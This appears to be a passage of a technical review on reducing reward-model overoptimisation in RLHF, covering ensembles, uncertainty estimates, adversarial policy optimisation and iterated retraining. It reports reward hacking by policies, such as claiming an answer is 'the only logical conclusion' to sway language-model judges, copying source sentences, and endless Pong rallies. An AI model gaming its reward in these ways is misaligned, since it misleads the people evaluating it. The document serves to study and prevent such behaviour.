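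Making ensemble members more varied does not necessarily remove the errors they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics. The reward was based on the probability that a language model acting as a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With one judge, accuracy rose above 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept increasing, because the policy had learned to write that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

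Rentschler and Roberts averaged four judges from different model families, which made the reward smoother but did not stop accuracy from collapsing. The policy learned to produce arguments that most of the judges accepted. The judges were prompted language models, not reward models trained on comparisons, and one of them was the policy itself, which kept changing during training. Rentschler and Roberts tested only an average, so a more pessimistic way of combining the scores might have delayed the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer for just 1% of the training problems largely prevented it.

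### Newer tests and the cost of scale

More recent results are less favourable than those from 2023. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested the variance penalty by comparing an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a single model of similar total size. The table gives win rates against human-written reference responses, as measured by a gold model.

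| Policy and task | Supervised model | Single reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

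The ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four summarisation settings and better in both settings with general instructions. In those two, training with the single model made the policy worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The ensemble usefully prevented this decline, but it left the policy at about its starting level.

The ensembles may have done poorly because their members were small, though larger members did not improve the ensemble for the smallest Pythia policy. Three members may also be too few, since Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gain from adding a fourth. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the consistent losses on summaries make it hard to argue that a pessimistic ensemble is a safe default.

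Afrin and Shihab compared more ways of combining scores in a best-of-32 test on school mathematics. Averaging the scores of all five judges selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.2% for the average single judge. The minimum, the variance penalty and more elaborate weightings did not differ reliably from the plain mean. However, the language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to select and the test could easily have missed a modest difference between these methods.

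The ensembles that Coste, Eisenstein, Ono and their respective colleagues used to train policies had members of at most 3 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Resource demands are probably a large part of the reason. Every member needs its own training run and has to score every response. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts the storage for ten reward models at about 90 gigabytes, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the compute ensembles need as prohibitive for large language models in online RLHF.

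A developer could also use the same resources for one larger reward model. Google's results allow a rough comparison between an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, and a single 3-billion-parameter model. On summaries with best-of-64, the ensemble with different pretraining seeds won 85.0% of comparisons and the single model won 85.3%. In reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensemble scored higher, at 2.04 against 1.73. But an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models scored far lower than a single 770-million-parameter model, at −0.82 against 1.43. Under strong optimisation, several good reward models can therefore outperform one slightly better model, but combining several poor models does not match a single good one. Averaging the members' weights into one network, or estimating uncertainty from a single reward model,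 avoids most of the extra computation of scoring each response several times.

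## Cheaper estimates of a reward model's uncertainty

The memory and compute needed to run an ensemble grow in proportion to its size. Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, in addition to the policy's memory, and have to produce 20,480 scores for a batch of 4,096 responses. Methods that need less memory and compute keep one large network and try to get an uncertainty estimate, or at least some of an ensemble's robustness, from it.

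### Several heads or adapters on one network

In a reward model, a large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and a small head turns the features into a score. In the 2-billion-parameter reward models of *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the head has just 2,048 weights, one for each feature. Using an ensemble of such heads adds almost no computation, because the network processes each response once and every head scores the same features.

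Sharing the network makes the members more alike. If the heads are linear and train on the same comparisons with a penalty on large weights, they all end up at the same single best set of weights, regardless of their random starts. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, uses small neural networks as heads and adds a loss term that pulls each one towards its own starting weights. Where the comparisons contain too little information to outweigh this pull, the heads stay near their different starting weights, so their scores differ on responses with unfamiliar features.

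Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also changes the features. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, W contains 16.8 million weights and the adapter contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five adapters on one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Together, the adapters had 1.25% as many weights as the model.

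They found that ensembles of ordinary adapters estimated uncertainty poorly, probably because the adapters were too similar. B starts at zero, so every adapter initially leaves the network unchanged, and training then makes only small changes. To make the adapters differ more, they stacked the A matrices and rewarded a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. For two adapters with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and 1.41 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rewarding a high ratio makes the adapters respond to different directions in their input, but it doesn't guarantee that their final scores differ.

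With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% for an ensemble of plain adapters and 72.0% for an ensemble of diverse ones. With a model of about 350 million parameters, both kinds of ensemble reached 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for full fine-tuning.

During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the plain ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats. It then barely distinguished good responses from those of overoptimised policies at 50 to 100 nats. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose more gradually. This is only an indirect check, since it compares uncertainty with distance from the starting policy rather than with the reward model's error. Training on the diverse ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, while subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented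 it across four seeds. In a second task, question answering, the penalised policy also had higher gold scores, but the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to check.

Adapters save memory but not much scoring time. Each one changes the network's internal calculations, so five adapters still need five passes over every response.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

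With a linear head, it is possible to calculate how uncertain the weights are without training several heads. Let e be the vector of a response's features, and add up the products eeᵀ for all the responses in the reward model's training data. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, so that the sum has an inverse, gives a matrix M. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of a new response as

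U = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b sets the width of the confidence interval.

Suppose there are two features, and M has 10,000 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first feature is often large in the training data, so the comparisons determine its weight precisely. The second is nearly always close to zero, so very different weights on it fit the comparisons about equally well. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of b × √(1/10,000), or 0.01b. The uncertainty is 0.2b for features (0, 1) and 0.6b for (0, 3). Uncertainty is therefore higher when a response depends on features that were rare in training, and it grows as those features become more extreme.

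The calculation takes little compute because M⁻¹ stays the same throughout reinforcement learning. With 2,048 features, it takes about 4.2 million multiplications per response, far fewer than running a network with 2 billion parameters. It also works with a reward model that is already trained.

Zhang and colleagues compared the estimate, U, with actual error in gold-model experiments. The policy and proxy each had 7 billion parameters, and the gold model had 13 billion. The team flipped 30% of the labels and used no KL penalty. U generally rose as PPO widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, both on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. The uncertainty estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and using five models did not fix this. The comparison is encouraging, but both the gap and the uncertainty tend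 to grow during a run, so some of the agreement may reflect only that shared trend. A method that picks between responses to one prompt also needs the estimate to rank individual errors correctly.

### Training against the least favourable weights

A developer could subtract U from each response's score, as with an ensemble's variance penalty. Zhang and colleagues instead propose adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), which assumes the worst about the head's weights as a whole. Let φ be the estimated weights, and let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The estimated advantage over the reference responses is then φ·g. Now consider every alternative set of weights ψ that satisfies

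(ψ − φ)ᵀM(ψ − φ) ≤ b²

This region is narrow in directions the data cover well and wide in the others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest advantage that any weights in the region can give is

φ·g − b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The policy maximises this quantity minus a KL penalty.

AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response because it considers a single error in the weights, which can overrate some responses while underrating others. In the two-feature example, suppose half the policy's responses have features (0, 1) and half have (0, −1), and the reference responses average (0, 0). A penalty on each response would subtract 0.2b from all of them. If the second weight is 0.1 too high, the reward model overrates the first half and underrates the second half by 0.1 each, so the average score is correct. Here g is zero, so AdvPO subtracts nothing. For the same reason, the policy can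 move towards the reference responses without a penalty, which helps only if those responses are good.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

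| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5% to 19% | 84% to 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

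Much of the large gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. The fairest test of the uncertainty estimate is therefore to compare AdvPO with PPO using the same references, and AdvPO's lead there is too small on either task to be significant at the 5% level in a simple test. The team also chose PPO's final checkpoint by its highest proxy score, which favours overoptimised checkpoints, but rejected AdvPO checkpoints whose uncertainty kept rising. The LoRA ensemble did surprisingly badly. AdvPO beat it on dialogue by far more than it beat plain PPO, which suggests that the adapters may have made the policy worse, though the team did not compare the ensemble with plain PPO directly.

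### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also predict a distribution of possible scores for each response. According to Hahami and colleagues, a 2024 method by Dorka learns this distribution by quantile regression and trains the policy on its lower quantiles. Quantile regression penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other. For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per point when the prediction is above the observed value and 0.1 per point when it is below. The average loss is lowest when 10% of observed values lie below the prediction. If half the observed values for a response are 4 and half are 0, the mean is 2 but the 10% quantile is 0, so a policy trained on that quantile receives no reward for the response.

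The width of such a distribution may have little to do with how unfamiliar the response is. Annotators can disagree about an ordinary response, and a model that predicts the spread of their ratings will correctly give it a wide distribution. *RewardUQ* distinguishes this uncertainty from the kind caused by too little data. For a response unlike the training data, the predicted width can be wrong in the same way as the score, because both are outputs of the network.

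A Bayesian last layer measures the shortage of data directly. It starts with a normal distribution over the head's possible weights and updates it with the comparisons. The updated distribution has no simple formula, so developers approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, which is called the Laplace approximation. The score's standard deviation is then √(eᵀH⁻¹e), which has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' estimate but uses the matrix H instead of M. H adds up products of the feature differences between the two responses in each pair, whereas M uses each response's features separately.

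H describes the information in comparisons more accurately than M. Suppose the first feature is 1 for both responses in every training pair. It cancels out of every score gap, so the comparisons give no information about its weight, and H correctly leaves that weight undetermined. M counts the feature once for every training response, which makes its weight look well determined. The full formula also multiplies each pair's contribution by p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, so pairs with nearly certain outcomes count for less. The factor is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for one predicted at 95%. *RewardUQ* omits this factor to save computation.

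The resulting distribution of scores is normal, so the variance penalty used for ensembles is exact here, but the variance still has to be realistic. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary training labels don't record how strong a preference was, since a pair that annotators would split 51 to 49 gets the same label as one they would split 99 to 1. They suggest graded labels, which AI annotators can provide by stating their confidence.

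*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters and used the resulting uncertainty estimates to reduce overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. These estimates include uncertainty about the adapted features, which a Bayesian last layer treats as fixed.

### Averaging the weights of several models

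Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, combine several fine-tuned reward models by averaging their weights into one network. Training takes as much compute as training an ensemble, but scoring takes only as much as running a single model. Averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the scores for linear heads on the same features, but only approximately for whole networks, and only if the members' weights are close enough to each other.

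Averaging the weights of two models can fail when those weights are far apart, even if the models give identical scores. Suppose the score is a × b × x, where x is the input. One model has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = −1, so both give a score of x. Averaging makes both weights zero, so the merged model scores every input zero. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually avoid this problem. Models from different pretraining runs generally do not, so simple weight averaging is unsuitable for them, although Eisenstein and colleagues found that they form the most diverse ensembles.

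Hahami and colleagues describe weight averaging as losing information about the distribution of scores but gaining robustness. The merged model can smooth out errors that differ between members, but it outputs only one score, so it provides no measure of disagreement to penalise.

### Penalising features that are hard to predict

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second network to estimate how unfamiliar a response is. Some reinforcement learning methods encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations where a predictor makes large errors. Yu and colleagues penalise such errors instead. They train a small network, using only typical responses, to predict the features in an intermediate layer of a frozen reward model. The network is not trained to be accurate on other kinds of response, so a large squared error suggests that a response is unusual.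 They scale the reward and this error to mean 0 and variance 1, then subtract a multiple of the error from the reward to get the final score.

The typical responses needed no labels. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, generated them by answering training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The error therefore measures how far a response is from the policy's usual answers, which may differ from the responses used to train the reward model.

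Without retraining the predictor, the team tested the method with best-of-n on new GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
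| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Subtracting the prediction error helped on all three benchmarks, and on GSM8K it removed most of the decline at large n. But on the other two, ignoring the reward model worked best, so those results are weak evidence of how well the penalty can correct a useful reward model.

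Part of the gain comes from answer formatting. The questions required a final answer in a set format, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that left it out. In one case, it ranked a wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, while the combined score ranked it 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems, the penalty filters out many responses that contain the right answer but don't follow the format. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

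Accuracy depended on the features the predictor learned. On GSM8K at n = 512, the best accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with the outputs of a random network. A large predictor with a prediction error of 0.127 did worse at n = 512 than a small one with an error of 0.242, reaching 80.2% compared with 82.2%. The large predictor probably also learned to predict the features of unusual responses, which makes them harder to detect.

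Yu and colleagues tested the method by measuring the accuracy of the selected answers. They did not compare the penalty with the size of the reward model's error. At n = 512, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is at most about 5.2 nats. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, and it could also train the policy to write bad responses whose features are easy to predict.

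### Differences that the features ignore

Two responses with identical features get the same score from any head and the same uncertainty from the last-layer formulas. Suppose one summary correctly gives a poster's age as 28 and another says 38. If the network's features do not reflect whether the number matches the post, the false summary gets the same uncertainty as the true one. The predictor in Yu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because its target is the same for both summaries.

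More comparisons of the same kind can make the estimate more misleading. Four times as many comparisons make M about four times as large, which halves U, but they don't add the information missing from the features.

Zhang and colleagues account for imperfect features by adding a constant to their theorem's bound on the reward model's error. They leave the constant out of U because it is the same for every response. But the constant is only an upper limit, and the actual error from imperfect features can be large for some responses and zero for others.

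*RewardUQ* gives some evidence about how much the features matter. It compared small heads, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian linear head and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varied scores. The tests used Qwen 3 models, three training sets and the response pairs in RewardBench, but no reinforcement learning. A method did well if its confidence intervals for the two responses in a pair were separate when it ranked them correctly and overlapped when it ranked them wrongly.

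The Bayesian head led in most settings, but small heads did better when trained on one of the three datasets. Both methods keep the network frozen, and both did considerably better when it had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose network, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, whose training also changes the features. A developer who wants a low-compute last-layer estimate should therefore start from a network already trained as a reward model, which most earlier studies did not do.

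## Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons

An uncertainty estimate can lower a doubtful score, but it does not supply the right one. For that, developers need new judgements of the responses the policy writes now. Iterated RLHF collects them in repeated rounds:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. Annotators choose the better response in each pair.
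3. Developers train a new reward model, usually from the same starting weights as before and on the old and new comparisons together.
4. They train a policy against the new reward model, whose weights stay fixed until the round ends. The policy either restarts from the supervised model or continues from the previous round.
5. The resulting policy writes the responses for the next round.

The earlier example, in which quality peaks at an answer length of 400 words, shows what the loop can correct. Suppose each new reward model is a straight line fitted to answers of the policy's current length. Each round starts from the previous round's policy and changes its average answer length by 100 words for every point of the line's slope.

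| Rounds completed | Frozen reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 words, quality 2.44 | 150 words, quality 2.44 |
| 1 | 275 words, quality 3.61 | 275 words, quality 3.61 |
| 2 | 400 words, quality 4.00 | 338 words, quality 3.90 |
| 3 | 525 words, quality 3.61 | 369 words, quality 3.98 |
| 4 | 650 words, quality 2.44 | 384 words, quality 3.99 |

The frozen line keeps its slope of 1.25, so the policy overshoots the best length. Retraining flattens the line as outputs approach 400 words, so the policy's outputs lengthen more slowly.

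The result depends on how far the policy moves between retrainings. If each round moved it four times as far, the first round would take it from 150 words to 650. The refitted line would have a slope of −1.25, and the second round would take the policy back to 150. The policy would alternate between the two lengths indefinitely, and since quality is 2.44 at both, retraining would not improve it.

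*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) relates this problem to performative prediction, the theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's responses produces the same reward model. An existing theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to a stable model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition, so the loop is not guaranteed to converge.

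### From video games to chat assistants

The loop is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared one- to two-second video clips of the agent's latest behavior, and the reward model learned from their answers while the agent kept training, rather than in separate rounds. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on the robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

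The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, with about the same number of labels. They simulated these labels from the true reward, so human error could not have affected the results. The agents did poorly because the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips presumably showed many missed balls and few winning shots, so the reward model had little chance to learn that winning a point is better than prolonging a rally.

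Christiano and colleagues collected more labels early in training than late. For Atari, they started with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour, then let the labelling rate fall to about half its initial value after 5 million frames and a third after 10 million. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019. During a run, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. After an initial batch of labels, they scheduled the rest at a decreasing rate. The share of these due by a fraction f of the run was 1 − (1 − f)², which is 44% a quarter of the way through and 75% halfway through.

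"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" compared online collection, in which people also labeled text from the policy as it trained, with offline collection, in which they labeled only the original model's text. For continuing stories in a given style, with 5,000 labels, the choice made almost no difference. People preferred the online policy's text in 50% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 52% for vivid description. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, they preferred it in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. The style tasks needed very little data, and their policies stayed within about 10 nats of the reference policy, so their reward models had less unfamiliar text to score.

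In the summarization experiments on Reddit posts, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs may be almost as large as the advantage of online collection.

The same experiment exposed a problem that fresh comparisons cannot fix. The online policies copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labellers can check for copying quickly. Retraining corrects a reward model's mistakes about what labellers will choose, but if labellers rely on a poor shortcut, the reward model learns that shortcut more precisely with every round.

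Ziegler and colleagues thought continuous collection had made this worse. By the time the quality checks identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers were often already in the training data. The system was also hard to debug, because a fault in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. They recommended working in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains, and most later developers have done so.

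### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons in batches for an early chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic first collected 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness on responses from its initial model, then 52,000 on responses chosen by best-of-n, usually with n = 16. It collected a final 22,000 on responses from a succession of policies trained by reinforcement learning, which it updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

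In each round, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several policies at once. Their KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.001). At a divergence of 100 nats, which their policies usually stayed below, it lowered the reward by only 0.1 points, and they suspected they could have dropped it. Any protection against overoptimisation must therefore have come mostly from other sources, including the fresh data.

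Bai and colleagues tested whether the new comparisons were better, not just more numerous, by training two reward models on equal amounts of data. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used the same number drawn equally from the initial model, best-of-n and the weekly policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is probably the cleanest evidence from human judges that the source of the comparisons matters. However, the result comes from one run of each kind, and the test does not separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of best-of-n.

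Even with the weekly rounds, crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies diverged from the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Meta says it collected new comparisons before each version to keep the reward model in distribution. As a check, it also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public data. The two kinds of score had not diverged, which Meta tentatively credits to the repeated updates. The reward models could still have shared errors, because Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public comparisons.

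The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. At that stage, Meta trained each version to imitate only the best-scoring responses from the version immediately before it, so an ability that one version lost was missing from the next version's training examples. Meta then began including the best responses from all earlier versions and reports that this solved the problem, though it gives no figures.

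*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on conversational models in commercial use, gives more direct evidence of how quickly a reward model can go out of date. Its developers added each new batch of comparisons to the training data and tested every reward model on every batch. On batches newer than their training data, reward models picked the preferred response about 55–60% of the time in static chat data and 50–55% in interactive chats, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model whose training data included the batch of 29 December 2024 scored 74.2% on that batch's static data and 66.9% on its interactive chats. Adding new batches did not make the reward models worse on old ones.

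Accuracy close to chance on the next batch is a strong reason to retrain the reward model. Changes in the policy may not fully explain the low accuracy, because batches can also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions. The developers conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. If so, a new reward model would have been needed even if the policy had not changed.

### An estimate of what k rounds add

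Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeated rounds from their law for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d, so that each covers d/k. One round then adds

(d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k))

to the gold score. Multiplying by k and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k gives the total:

d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

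Dividing the same distance into k rounds adds b × d × log k to what a single round would achieve over the whole distance.

With the invented constants from before, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a single round covering a distance of 10 ends at a gold score of 0.70. Splitting the same distance into four rounds of 2.5 adds 0.52 per round, for a total of about 2.1. Going from one round to two raises the total by 0.69, a third round raises it by another 0.41 and a fourth by 0.29, so each additional round helps less.

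The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add across rounds, so four rounds of 6.25 nats count as 100 nats in total rather than 25. Gao and colleagues base the second assumption on their unpenalised runs, in which d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic's final reward model correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs from the initial model, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from the weekly policies. If better responses are harder to tell apart, a later round may well achieve less than an earlier one over the same distance, though more data could have the opposite effect. The formula also predicts, absurdly, that a million rounds over the same distance of 10 would raise the gold score by 14.5 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some number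 of rounds, because their law must fail below some minimum distance. They did not test it with repeated rounds.

### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, while a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the annotators. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds, and one with four.

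Retraining clearly reduced overoptimisation. Above a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the gold scores of first-round policies fell below zero, while those of fourth-round policies that had restarted from the supervised model stayed positive. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup. The full distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart again at high divergence in every round.

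The researchers varied three parts of the loop, starting with the training data for the new reward model. Pooling all the comparisons so far gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Scores were lower when they used only the latest 1,000 comparisons or 1,000 drawn equally from each round.

Pooling comparisons from several rounds could hurt a reward model that is too simple to fit them all. In the length example, a straight line fitted to the pooled comparisons would average the slopes from each round, so it would still reward longer answers after the policy had reached the best length. A reward model that can represent the curve avoids this problem because old comparisons help it learn the left side and new ones the right. Pooling worked here, which suggests that even these small reward models were limited more by a lack of data than by their capacity.

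By the fourth round, though, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the others, and Wolf and colleagues did not compare it with one trained on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model alone. The setups limited to 1,000 comparisons are better evidence for fresh comparisons, because they also improved greatly on the first round. They had no more data than the first reward model, only data from later policies.

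Next, the researchers tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked considerably better and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Pooling needs only one reward model to score each response during policy training, but retraining takes longer as the data accumulate.

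The third choice, where the policy starts each round, had a large effect. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved every time with the same method of choosing comparisons, so the reward models were evidently good enough to train a fresh policy but not to correct one that had already overoptimised.

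Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy writes much the same thing on each attempt, so it rarely produces a better response for PPO to reinforce. The KL penalty did not help because they measured it from each round's starting policy, so, as with reference resets, nothing pulled the policy back towards the supervised model.

They also tried a compromise, which sets the weights at the start of each round to

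(1 − η) × previous starting weights + η × trained weights

With η = 0.5, for example, the next round begins halfway between the last round's start and finish. Average gold scores rose steadily under this method, and more so with larger reward models, but they did not catch up with full restarts within four rounds. The method also did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. However, full restarts discard whatever the policy has learned, so this method might overtake them over many more rounds.

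Gao and colleagues' formula fits a policy that continues from round to round, which was the worst choice in these results. It does not describe a policy that restarts, because that policy covers the whole distance again in every round and its distances do not accumulate. Early stopping would probably have made continuing safer, because each later round would have started from a policy that was not yet damaged.

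All the models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the largest reward model had less than half as many parameters as the policy. The first round may also have been unusually weak, because it used only 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than chance. If so, later rounds would look more helpful than they would be to a developer with plenty of data. The ranking of the methods is therefore more likely to carry over to larger models than the size of the gains or the plateau after three rounds.

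### When to retrain

Evidence on when to retrain is limited because adding a round usually also means adding comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work on a restricted dialogue task in which continuous and batched collection performed about equally well in simulation. Beyond that, developers have to judge when the current reward model has stopped being reliable.

One way to check whether the reward model is out of date is to test it on each new batch of comparisons before training on that batch, as in the comparison of batches in *CharacterFlywheel*. A sharp fall in accuracy shows that it is. But the result arrives only after annotators have labelled the batch, and by then the policy may have trained for too long.

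Bai and colleagues tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to score it. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. A developer could stop when the scores diverge and collect new comparisons. But both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers judging the same models' responses, so they can make the same mistakes, and the policy may already be getting worse by the time their scores differ.

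### Which responses to label

Annotators can judge only a small fraction of what a policy writes, so developers would like to choose the most useful pairs. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by the disagreement within an ensemble of three reward models. They gathered ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and each model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip. People then compared the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.107 and would rank high. If all three predictions are 0.5, the variance is zero, and a label is less likely to reduce disagreement because every model already predicts a close call.

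On some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most gave worse results than choosing pairs at random, and Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation. Gleave and Irving later found that disagreement among three reward models only weakly predicts their error, which suggests one reason, although their finding comes from text summaries. Another reason is that the method ignores how training will change the policy. Reward models may disagree most about responses that all of them score badly, which training will make rarer anyway, whereas the harmful errors are in responses that score too high.

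Language-model developers have mostly relied on simpler rules. Anthropic's best-of-n comparisons and weekly policies both concentrated labelling on high-scoring responses, where the existing data were thinnest. For Llama 2, Meta took the two responses in a pair from different versions of the model and varied the randomness of sampling. It also used both the new model and its predecessor in the next round of labelling, so it could check whether the new one was better without extra labelling. Such pairs also fit Wen and colleagues' finding that, for PPO, accuracy on pairs of a high-quality and a middling response best predicts the outcome.

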